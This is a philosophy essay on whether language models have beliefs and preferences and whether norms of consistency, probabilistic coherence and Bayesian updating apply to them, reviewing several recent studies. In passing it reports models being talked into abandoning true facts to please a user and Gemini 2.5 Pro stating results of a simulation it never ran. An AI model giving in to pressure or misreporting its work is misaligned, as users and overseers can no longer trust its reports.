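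Hofweber and colleagues would still say that a false state would be no worse than a true one if it predicted the text equally well. But a toad that snapped at shadows would be no worse off either if it still got as much to eat. If serving some further end prevents a state from having truth as its standard, the argument also counts against animals having beliefs, and perhaps against our having them, since natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why predicting text differs from surviving in this respect.

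Their argument also allows for beliefs about text. Training penalises a base model for giving a low probability to the token that came next, so its predictions about text can be right or wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say that if language models have any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. A base model could then be mistaken about which word usually follows "bulls hate the colour" without having any beliefs about bulls.

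### Believing and pretending

The argument about truth has an implication for simulated people that Hofweber and colleagues do not draw themselves. Suppose a researcher tells a fine-tuned model to answer as a nurse who ignores base rates, and it says that the chance of Down's syndrome is 80%. The answer is false but fits the role, and the model would have failed to portray the nurse if it had given the correct answer, 17%. The false answer therefore resembles imagining or pretending more than believing.

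The same words can be subject to different standards, depending on the model and the task.

| Model and task | What the answer is supposed to do | When "80%" succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model continuing a nurse's words | Fit the text | If such text usually continues that way |
| Fine-tuned model asked for the chance of Down's syndrome | Be true | Never, since the chance is about 17% |
| Fine-tuned model playing the nurse | Fit the character | If such a nurse would say 80% |
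| Fine-tuned model asked what the nurse would say | Be true about the nurse | If such a nurse would say 80% |

In the last two cases, the model gives the same number and succeeds under the same condition, but it makes a claim about the nurse only in the last case. Similarly, an actor and a psychologist might both say "80%", the actor as a line in a play and the psychologist as a prediction.

A persona prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any beliefs the model had before the role-play may still be there. It may believe that the chance is 17% and also that a nurse like the one it portrays would say 80%. The belief about the nurse is true or false in the ordinary way. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and others in which simple classifiers could detect the beliefs a model attributed to different characters in a story from the model's internal activity. This suggests that a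 model can keep track of a character's beliefs, but not that it also has its own view. A model could portray the nurse well by knowing only what such nurses say.

Some persona prompts don't call for pretence. A hospital might tell a model to be a friendly nurse because it wants patients to get accurate information in a reassuring tone. If the model then tells a real patient 80%, it has made a mistake. It is unclear whether the "Rationality Check!" prompt calls for pretence, so a wrong answer could express a false belief or be a successful performance.

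Ending a role-play can help show whether a false claim expresses the model's own belief or only belongs to the role. Suppose a model plays a man who insists that his sleeping pills are safe with alcohol. The user then ends the role-play and asks whether she can drink alcohol with her own sleeping pills. If the model warns her not to, the error belonged to the role. If it tells her she can, it may believe what the man said, or it may still be playing him. Asking the same question in a new conversation, without the role-play, would help distinguish these explanations.

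On Marks and colleagues' account, the warning comes from the Assistant, which is a character too. Hofweber and colleagues' argument still gives a reason to call the Assistant's answers beliefs and the man's pretence. Fine-tuning for truthfulness rewards what the Assistant says for being true, whereas the man's lines are good if they suit him. The man might still have beliefs of his own if Keeling and Street are right that some simulated characters have minds.

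Role-play also affects how researchers can measure belief. Hofweber and colleagues measure how strongly a model believes something by how likely it is to answer yes rather than no. They say this measure captures only "revealed belief" and would not work for a model that can lie. Similarly, a model playing Rosa, the astrologer, will probably say yes when asked whether Saturn affects careers, but that answer reflects Rosa's beliefs and may not reflect the model's.

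### The objection that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that "80%" means anything when a model produces it, which we have assumed so far. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none of these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong to endlessly many possible languages.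 These intentions need not be conscious. Sita intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she says the words.

On their view, nothing in a language model plays this part. The system converts text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. All of its training is in predicting tokens, so any intentions the model had would be intentions to predict tokens. Readers supply the meaning, as they might if an ant left a trail in the sand that happened to spell a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that we can learn a lot by reading outputs this way.

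If they are right, a model that outputs 80% in one sentence and 17% in the next hasn't contradicted itself, because it hasn't said anything about a baby. A psychologist could still check how often the model's answers match those of nurses, because she only needs to be able to read the answers. The model could also still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences without understanding them still has beliefs. But we couldn't discover the model's beliefs, if it has any, by taking its sentences at face value.

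The case against intentions in models is weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a token only starts with a fixed representation, which each layer of the network then updates using the words that came before. "Bat" can therefore have a different representation after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still rely on their claim that any set of internal states can be interpreted in many ways, but that claim doesn't depend on how the system numbers its tokens.

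Their description of fine-tuning as more token prediction is also incomplete. It fits training on example answers, but not training on ratings, where the answer with the highest reward may not appear in any dataset.

Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite conclusion, that language models use language meaningfully and have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their book responds to earlier critics, but its main strategy also applies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. They start from the observation that a model answers when we ask it for the capital of Spain. Answering is an action, and actions are good evidence of intentions. If a critic objects that nothing can answer a question without a certain kind of intention, Cappelen and Dever can agree and conclude that the model has that kind of intention.

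They illustrate the method with a murder case. Suppose Smith has signed a confession, and someone objects that the murderer must own a gun and that fewer than half the people in the area own one. We should conclude that Smith probably owns a gun. But if the only evidence against Smith is that he owed the victim money, and a careful search has turned up no gun, we should start to doubt that he did it. The method is sound, but its result depends on which side has the better evidence.

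Cappelen and Dever think that models understand their users, because people are excellent at detecting mental states and millions of users judge that models understand them. They reject the idea that these users are only pretending. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain the same judgements if fluent text leads people to find meaning in it whether or not there is any. In that case, people would be about equally likely to judge that a model understands them whether or not it does. By Bayes' theorem, their judgements would then barely change the probability that the model understands anything, however many people agree.

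Cappelen and Dever argue that a model trained only on text can still refer to things. We can talk about Plato although none of us has met him, because a chain of speakers and writers connects our use of his name to him. Training on human writing, they say, puts a model at the end of many such chains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, responding to an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever, object that a chain isn't enough. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. To use the name for the emperor, the speaker must intend to use it as others have.

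But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require little for an implicit intention, only a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. A model seems to meet this requirement if it has a state that represents Napoleon the emperor and that state causes it to produce his name. They would reply that the state doesn't represent Napoleon, so the dispute is about what a model's internal states represent.

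Words can be meaningful without expressing a belief. Even if a model's words can have meaning, Rosa's claim about Saturn could still be part of a performance.

### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein use two tests for whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The first is whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and the second is whether it has stable dispositions to act. They think that models pass the first test and that it is still unclear whether they pass the second.

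To judge whether a model has representations, they look for states that carry information about the world, affect the model's behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

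A classifier could have computed the position from traces of the moves, so the researchers also edited the model's internal activity to change the state of a square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which indicates that it was using the representation. The model also did equally well on games with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

Othello is a closed system of rules, so a model of it shows little about how language models represent things in the real world. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore add evidence from larger models. Researchers found that internal activity in Llama 2 reflects where places are and when events happened, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

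Some results are less favourable. A later analysis suggests that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules. Some models that have learned that A is B also fail to recognise that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be very complex and sensitive to context. The same could be said of almost any failure, so the experiments that edit a model's internal activity are better evidence.

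Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that Othello-GPT has beliefs, because it was trained only to predict moves. A system can represent a square as black without believing that it is black, just as a person can imagine a black square. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a model might have beliefs if it internally marks claims as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. Some researchers report finding such marks, but others, including Levinstein, consider those studies flawed.

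The test of action matters most to interpretationists, such as Keeling and Street. In Goldstein and Levinstein's version, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A model that only writes text can still act in this sense, since a person who did everything by text message would still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents, models with access to files and other software, provide better evidence than chatbots. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes the fault is in a particular file.

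Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' behaviour results from a mix of training and instructions that may not produce a coherent set of desires. The first is not decisive, because an employee who works towards her manager's goals still has intentions. The second applies less to products that save notes between conversations. The third is more serious, because a system whose behaviour changes with small changes in wording is hard to describe as pursuing any goal.

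They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. In a recent example, Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 on five well-established facts, and found ways to talk models into abandoning or suspending their commitment to these facts. Some of the earlier models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers persuaded them that friends should trust each other. Some newer models held out longer. Because the researchers were looking for ways to make the models give in, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also don't show whether the models changed their minds or merely went along with the user.

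Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model could have beliefs even though its answers are unstable. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and goals, like the context agents described earlier. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. In that case, the model that accepted Barcelona could have believed throughout that the answer was Madrid, and its statements would be poor evidence of its beliefs.

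Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing how stable models are by checking whether their strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes. When a model simulates people, such a test must distinguish changes in strategy that the researcher asked for from those she didn't. Suppose a model has $100 to divide with another player. If it offers $50 when told to play a generous person and $10 when told to play a miser, it has followed its instructions, and its own beliefs and aims may be the same in both cases. If it makes the same two offers because one prompt says "divide" and the other says "split", neither role explains the difference, and it is harder to attribute a stable aim to the model.

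## Consistency of belief as a standard for language models

Someone who believes that a screening test is reliable and also believes that it isn't must be wrong on one count, whatever the test is like. Hofweber and colleagues trace the demand for consistent beliefs to what people are trying to represent, which is the world. The world contains no contradictions, even when witnesses disagree or evidence conflicts, so beliefs that contradict each other can't all describe it correctly.

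A base model learns from text that contains contradictions. Some pages in its training data praise a test that others dismiss, and the model has to predict both. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that requiring a base model to be consistent would go against its basic aim of learning the data. They think the requirement does apply to a model that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness, if it has beliefs, because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true.

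Hofweber and colleagues go too far in claiming that inconsistent text should produce an inconsistent model. A historian can accurately describe ten conflicting memoirs of a battle without contradicting herself, because it is consistent to say that one general blamed the weather and another blamed his orders. A base model could likewise keep track of who tends to write what. But its training doesn't penalise contradictory states that predict the text as well as consistent ones, so Hofweber and colleagues can still say that consistency isn't a standard for it.

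### Reading credences off token probabilities

Degrees of belief can be inconsistent too. According to probabilism, a rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, obey the axioms of probability, so her credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. To test a model against this norm, researchers need numbers for its credences, but a model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than claims.

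Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a claim p is true and comparing how likely it is to agree with how likely it is to disagree:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to p, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. Dividing by as(p) + ds(p) excludes replies that do neither, such as saying that an AI can't discuss such issues. If a model assigns 0.56 probability to agreeing that the test is reliable, 0.14 to disagreeing and 0.30 to avoiding the question, its credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. Comparing only "yes" with "no" gives an approximation that is easier to compute.

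The formula allows incoherent credences. The model's credence that the test is not reliable comes from a separate question, so a model with credence 0.8 that the test is reliable may have credence 0.5, rather than 0.2, that it is not. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, since a definition that ruled out incoherent credences would make it impossible to find any. They also leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it is reliable", so that they can separately check whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

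That check is difficult because a model can express 80% confidence in two ways, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. It can give an answer a probability of 0.8, or it can give a probability of 1 to writing the answer followed by "I am 80% sure of it". Nobody knows which of these reflects a model's credence, and training on human ratings may shift models from one to the other. The simulated nurse's "80%" is a written statement. Even if the model gives that reply a probability of 0.6, it doesn't follow that anything has a credence of 0.6, or of 0.8, that the baby has Down's syndrome.

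The formula captures only revealed belief, so it also fails for a model that lies. To detect a lie, researchers would need evidence of the model's beliefs beyond the text it produces, and Hofweber and colleagues think it is unclear whether researchers could get any.

### Whose credence the formula measures

A persona prompt changes the credence that the formula gives. For the claim that Saturn affects people's careers, it might give 0.05 when a model answers for itself and 0.9 when the model plays Rosa, the astrologer. If both credences belonged to the network, its belief about astrology would change whenever a prompt gave it a different persona, so it makes more sense to attribute the 0.9 to Rosa. If language models only simulate agents, a view that Hase and colleagues also consider, the formula always measures the credence of the character the prompt produces, even when that character is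 the default assistant.

A researcher testing for coherence has to keep the prompt fixed, because different prompts can produce different characters. Suppose Rosa, a simulated astrologer, has a credence of 0.9 that Saturn affects careers, and the assistant has a credence of 0.95 that it doesn't. Their credences sum to 1.85, but neither character is incoherent. If Rosa has a credence of 0.9 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation, she is incoherent, whether or not that makes her a good imitation of an astrologer.

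### The accuracy argument

One argument that credences should obey the axioms of probability is that incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth. A standard measure of this distance is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Take someone with a credence of 0.7 that a test is reliable and 0.5 that it isn't. If the test is reliable, her score is

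(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34

and if it isn't, her score is

(0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74

Her credences sum to 1.2, which is 0.2 too much. If she subtracts 0.1 from each, she gets 0.6 and 0.4, and does better either way.

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

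In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the axioms of probability, there are others that obey them and score better for accuracy no matter what the world is like. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation obey the axioms, and no other pair scores better both when the claim is true and when it is false. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the proof supports the same norm for language models as for people, as long as the model aims at the truth.

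Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a false claim and 0.1 in its negation is coherent but scores 1.62, much worse than 0.74. The argument shows only that an incoherent thinker could have done better without any new evidence.

Joyce's proof assumes that whoever holds the beliefs aims to make them accurate, but a simulator may not have this aim. If one group of nurses is on average 70% confident that a test is reliable, and another group is on average 50% confident that it is unreliable, a simulator asked to predict these averages should answer 0.7 and 0.5. Changing its answers to 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce its squared error about the test by 0.02 but increase its squared error about the nurses from 0 to 0.02. The proof is still correct, but it gives the simulator no reason to change its answers.

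A base model is trained to predict text accurately. Its probabilities for the next token sum to 1, so they are coherent in that respect. But the probability that "yes" follows "Is the test reliable?" and the probability that "yes" follows "Is the test unreliable?" are predictions about two different texts. If people tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, both probabilities can be well over half and both predictions can be right.

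### When an inconsistent answer fits the text

A fine-tuned model is harder to judge, because its developers trained it both to predict inconsistent text and to be truthful. If it agrees with both a claim and its negation, it may have violated the norm of consistency, or it may have correctly modelled the text it was trained on. Hofweber and colleagues call this a conflict of norms, and they don't think people face it in the same way. A researcher can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

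Their remedy is to control the training text. If a model trained only on consistent text still contradicted itself, the contradictions could not be blamed on the text. But developers train ordinary models on huge amounts of text known to be inconsistent, and nobody can easily measure how inconsistent it is. Even in propositional logic, no known method can quickly check every large set of statements for consistency.

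Hase and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on text they had generated about a hypothetical world, using names and facts from the database Wikidata. The text stated each of 100,000 facts in ten plain sentences, at least six of which agreed, while the rest could name something else. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person had studied affected what job they probably had. The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to get the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach.

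The language model memorised more than 90% of the facts, but it was far from coherent. On average, its probabilities differed from the ideal ones by about 0.24, and the sum of the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.22. Hofweber and colleagues summarise the experiment more favourably, reporting that the model's probabilities appear to track the inconsistency of the text. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective.

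The experiment may not have removed the ambiguity it was meant to remove. The labels on plain statements were sometimes wrong, while the labels on negated statements were always correct. If seven out of ten sentences label a statement true and every sentence about its negation labels the negation false, a model that learns both frequencies perfectly will give the two probabilities of 0.7 and 0, which sum to 0.7 instead of 1. Some of the measured incoherence could therefore come from learning the text well.

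Hase and colleagues then edited single facts by training the model further on one new sentence. For example, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which in their invented world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new place of study but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a related fact, it always learned the edited fact but got the related one right only 1% of the time. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because the text a model learns from doesn't change during training, so the model never has to practise revising its beliefs, and a little more token prediction is unlikely to make it revise them.

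These results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the model had only 83 million parameters and, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, lacked some basic logical abilities that larger models have. Editing has also proved less effective than researchers once reported. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a success rate of 38.5% for single edits, compared with 96.8% in earlier work. The difference arose largely because the earlier tests gave the model parts of the right answer.

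### Whether the norm for updating applies

Bayes' theorem is also the standard for changing credences over time. After a positive test for Down's syndrome, the nurse's credence should rise from 0.05 to about 0.17. Hofweber and colleagues deny that this norm applies to current language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, whereas a language model perceives nothing, and training it on pictures from comic books wouldn't change that. Developers can alter a model's beliefs by editing or fine-tuning it, but that change comes from outside the model. A person who woke from an operation with a new belief would not have updated rationally either. The norm of consistency would still apply to her beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues think it also applies to an edited model's.

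But users often tell language models things, such as that the test was positive, and Hofweber and colleagues count being told things as a source of evidence for people. They explain why models lack perception but not why a user's message isn't evidence. They could reply that the message leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so the model will know nothing about the test in a new conversation. This is a good reason to deny that the network has updated, but not to deny that a context agent or a persona has. Rosa's credence can change when a user describes a study to her.

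To judge whether Rosa updates correctly, we need to know what she believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues stress that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ. Suppose Rosa starts with a credence of 0.9 that Saturn affects careers, and Dev, the astronomer, starts with 0.05. Both then read about a study whose result is four times as likely if Saturn has no effect. Rosa's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, which is a credence of 0.69, and Dev's credence falls to about 0.01. Both have followed Bayes' theorem, although Rosa still believes in astrology. If a simulated Rosa's credence dropped to 0.01, she would be closer to the truth but would have changed her belief more than the evidence warranted.

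The right response also depends on who supplies the evidence. Hase and colleagues describe some experiments in which models learned to rely more on informative sources, but also findings that models relied on poor signs of trustworthiness when answering questions from documents.

### Coherence and updating in recent models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested both norms. To test coherence, they asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked three rules, with ten scenarios for each. An event and its negation must have probabilities that sum to 1, a narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. (If someone bets according to probabilities that break these rules, a bookmaker can make sure that she loses money.)

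When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, which add up to 123%. By the accuracy argument, 23.5% and 76.5% would have been closer to the truth whatever China did. Gemini also gave a higher probability to Nvidia's share price closing below $140 during the year (90%) than to it closing below $150 (80%).

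When the questions were asked in sequence in a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules of probability in only 10% of scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, did so in one of 30. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved markedly. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply these rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

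The results across conversations probably exaggerate the problem. The software sampled the answers with some randomness, and Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a violation, so a model might have failed even if it was asked the identical question twice. They also treated courts "blocking" and "striking down" restrictions on postal voting as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These flaws less easily explain a total of 123%.

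Coherence within a conversation may be less impressive than it looks. A model that has already written 35% can subtract it from 100 when asked the opposite question, as Goldstein's context agent would, even if 35% poorly expressed its credence. The prompt also told each model that it was an expert predictor of future events, so the study tested the coherence of a simulated expert, not how the models would answer when simulating ordinary people, who often break these rules.

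To test updating, Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave the models the starting probabilities, the results of experiments and the formulas connecting them. In one example, the model had to identify one of four equally likely proteins from a single measurement. Two of the proteins were practically ruled out. The measured value had a likelihood of 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.012 for one called Nebulase, so the right probability for Xylocorein was

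0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967

With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B picked the right favourite but gave it a probability of only 0.643, compared with 0.967 when reasoning was on. None of the five models updated accurately without reasoning, but the three that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answers when it was on.

A harder version of the task had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a computer simulation, which it could not run, but it reported results as if it had run one. It gave a probability of 0.85 to a protein that should have had 0.26. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and got 0.27.

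These tasks supplied the starting probabilities, so they tested whether a model can calculate an update more than whether it revises its own credences. A game of twenty questions came closer to testing revision. As the answers came in, each model judged how well various animals fitted all of them together. The researchers compared these judgements with what Bayes' theorem implied from the model's own judgements about each question separately. Without reasoning, the models' overall judgements soon diverged from the implied ones, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning.

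This makes it difficult to argue that models can't update on evidence in a conversation. It doesn't prove that the norm applies to them, because the norm applies only if the numbers are something's credences. A spreadsheet can apply Bayes' theorem too, and a spreadsheet with a wrong formula is faulty but not irrational.

### How well a belief survives other beliefs

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how easily other information would undermine them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris.

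They measured stability in 12 models released between February 2024 and March 2025. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity, rather than from its answers to questions, whether it treated a statement as true, false or neither. Statements classified as true counted as the model's beliefs. For each belief P, they took every other statement x that the model did not treat as false, gave the model the sentence "Given x, P", and estimated the probability of P from the model's activity. The stability of P is the share of these statements for which that probability stayed above the model's threshold for belief. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

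This method doesn't rely on the model's answers, so it might help with models that lie. But it doesn't show whose beliefs the classifiers detect, since Lampinen and others found that such patterns of activity can change with the persona.

The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied every condition of a version of probability theory that allows statements to be neither true nor false. But the typical distance from the nearest coherent set was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. A test that records only whether a model breaks the rules, like Filbry and colleagues' test, would not distinguish these small gaps from Gemini's 123%. Measuring how far a model is from coherence is more informative, because hardly any person would pass an exact test either.

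Dies and colleagues also checked whether the stability of a model's beliefs predicts how it behaves when a user disagrees with it. They paired beliefs that were about equally probable but differed in stability, and challenged the model three times about each. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 and clearly ran the other way in one. The measure also counted any change in confidence, including increased confidence in the model's first answer.

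High stability isn't always desirable. A model gives way too easily if it accepts Barcelona as the capital of Spain because a user appeals to friendship, but its belief is too stable if it insists that a dangerous drug is safe whatever evidence it receives. The challenges in this experiment came from a user who merely disagreed. Researchers would have to vary how relevant and reliable the challenges are to find out whether models respond more to good evidence than to pressure.

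## Choice, preference and intention as standards for language models

Standards of practical rationality presuppose aims, preferences and intentions as well as beliefs. A nurse can have coherent beliefs about everything on her ward and still choose badly. To judge her choices, we need to know what she wants (such as free evenings), how she ranks her options (such as different shifts) and what she has already decided to do. An intention is a decision that lasts. Once she intends to retrain as a midwife, she stops asking whether to do it, looks for a course and turns down plans that would get in the way. If she intends to retrain and believes that she must apply by June, but never intends to apply, she is irrational even if all her beliefs are true.

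### What could play these parts in a language model

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. A persona may write "I want to keep my evenings free" without this affecting anything it writes later. If it then accepts every evening shift, it doesn't have the aim it stated. If it turns them down, asks colleagues to swap and applies for a job with fixed hours, attributing the aim to it helps us predict what it will write, which is roughly what interpretationists require for it to have the aim.

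Even then, the aim belongs at most to the persona. The same network can play another nurse who likes evenings, and nothing suggests that the network gains anything when either nurse gets what she wants. The researcher who wrote the prompt may not care about evenings either.

Preferences seem easier to find than intentions, since we can ask the model to choose between two shifts and see which answer it gives a higher probability. An intention could be a sentence in the conversation, a saved note, or an internal state, such as Claude's representation of the word "rabbit" before it wrote the rhyming line.

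Goldstein argues that a language model's word probabilities can't serve as preferences. An agent picks the action that best serves its desires, given its beliefs, whereas a language model outputs the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt. He concludes that the model's choices will form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, however large the model is.

### A circle made of consistent people

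Suppose a model has learned from the writing of 100 nurses, who rank day, evening and night shifts as follows. (Goldstein's example has the same proportions but calls the options A, B and C.)

| Ranking, best first | Nurses |
|---|---|
| Days, evenings, nights | 40 |
| Evenings, nights, days | 20 |
| Nights, days, evenings | 20 |
| Nights, evenings, days | 20 |

In three separate conversations, a researcher tells the model to answer as a nurse and choose between two of the shifts. If its probabilities match the nurses' rankings, they are

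P(days over evenings) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

P(evenings over nights) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

P(nights over days) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6

Software that always takes the most likely answer will choose days over evenings, evenings over nights, and nights over days. Someone could exploit these choices with what philosophers call a money pump. The software starts with evenings and pays a small fee to swap them for days, another to swap days for nights, and a third to swap nights for evenings, so it ends up with evenings again after paying three fees.

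No nurse has circular preferences, but the majority's preferences are circular because different nurses make up the majority in each comparison. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed the same thing about elections in the eighteenth century. A model can therefore agree with most people on every question and still make choices that would be irrational in one person, even when each person's preferences are consistent.

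Sampling the answers gets the proportions right but creates inconsistent individuals. If the model draws each answer independently, the chance that its three answers form a circle is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. A researcher who simulated 100 nurses this way would find about 28 with circular preferences. The researcher might then report that the model had reproduced human irrationality, although no real nurse in the example is irrational.

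Goldstein overstates the case in saying that any two rankings are enough to produce a circle of preferences when software samples from them. If half the nurses prefer days to evenings, the other half prefer evenings to days, and everyone puts nights last, no mixture of their answers forms a circle among the three shifts. The model could still lose money by paying to swap evenings for days and later paying to swap back.

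Circular choices don't always reveal circular preferences, even in people. Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, argues that a person's hypothetical choices between pairs of options can rationally be circular, but her actual valuations can't. This might happen, for example, when an offer carries information. A nurse offered nights or days might infer that the night shift is short of staff and choose it for that reason. This justification doesn't apply to the simulated nurse, because her circular choices come from combining different people's rankings.

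### Bets that lose in every outcome

Goldstein gives a similar case for bets. Suppose at most one party can win an election, and a model considers three sets of answers to questions about who will win.

| Greens | Liberals | Either party | Model's probability for this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 70% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.3 |

Each row is coherent. The model's most likely answer is 30% when it is asked about the Greens alone and 40% when it is asked about the Liberals alone. But in two of the rows the combined chance of the two parties is 30%, so the model gives that answer with probability 0.6, which makes it more likely than 70%, the sum of the first two answers.

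Now suppose the model has to name fair prices for bets that pay $100. It will pay $30 for a bet on the Greens and $40 for a bet on the Liberals, and it will charge $30 for a bet that pays if either party wins.

| Winner | Price of the bets it buys | Price of the bet it sells | Winnings | Payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | −$70 | +$30 | +$100 | −$100 | −$40 |
| Liberals | −$70 | +$30 | +$100 | −$100 | −$40 |
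| Neither | −$70 | +$30 | $0 | $0 | −$40 |

Philosophers call a set of bets that loses in every outcome a Dutch book. The loss here comes from treating the model's most likely answer as its overall estimate. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the loss by averaging. Her credence in a Green victory would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and the same method gives 25% for the Liberals and 46% for either party, which is their sum. A researcher could do the same for the model by sampling many answers to each question and averaging them.

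### Testing the premises

Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's answers to related questions come from one coherent set of probabilities, that the model is uncertain which answer is right, that each question is asked in a separate conversation, and that the software picks answers by their likelihood.

Goldstein calls the first assumption semantic coherence. It means, for example, that the probability of "yes" to "Will the Greens win?" equals the probability of "no" to "Will the Greens not win?" He treats this as an ideal, and a model could avoid the losing bets by departing from it in the right way. It could settle on 30% for the Greens and 40% for the Liberals, then force its answer for one or the other winning to be 70%, even though the text it learned from makes 30% a likelier answer. But it would then predict that text less accurately, which training penalises. Goldstein leaves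 open whether such a procedure could work for a whole language.

A model could also avoid this conflict by being certain. If it gave all its probability to the first row, it would answer 30%, 40% and 70%. Goldstein replies that training discourages extreme predictions, because people write different things about the same question and a good predictor has to spread its probability across them. He grants that a model without this spread may be conceivable. He has therefore shown something weaker than the "never" in his title, namely that a model can't have coherent choices together with word probabilities that are both semantically coherent and sufficiently uncertain, at least when the questions are asked separately.

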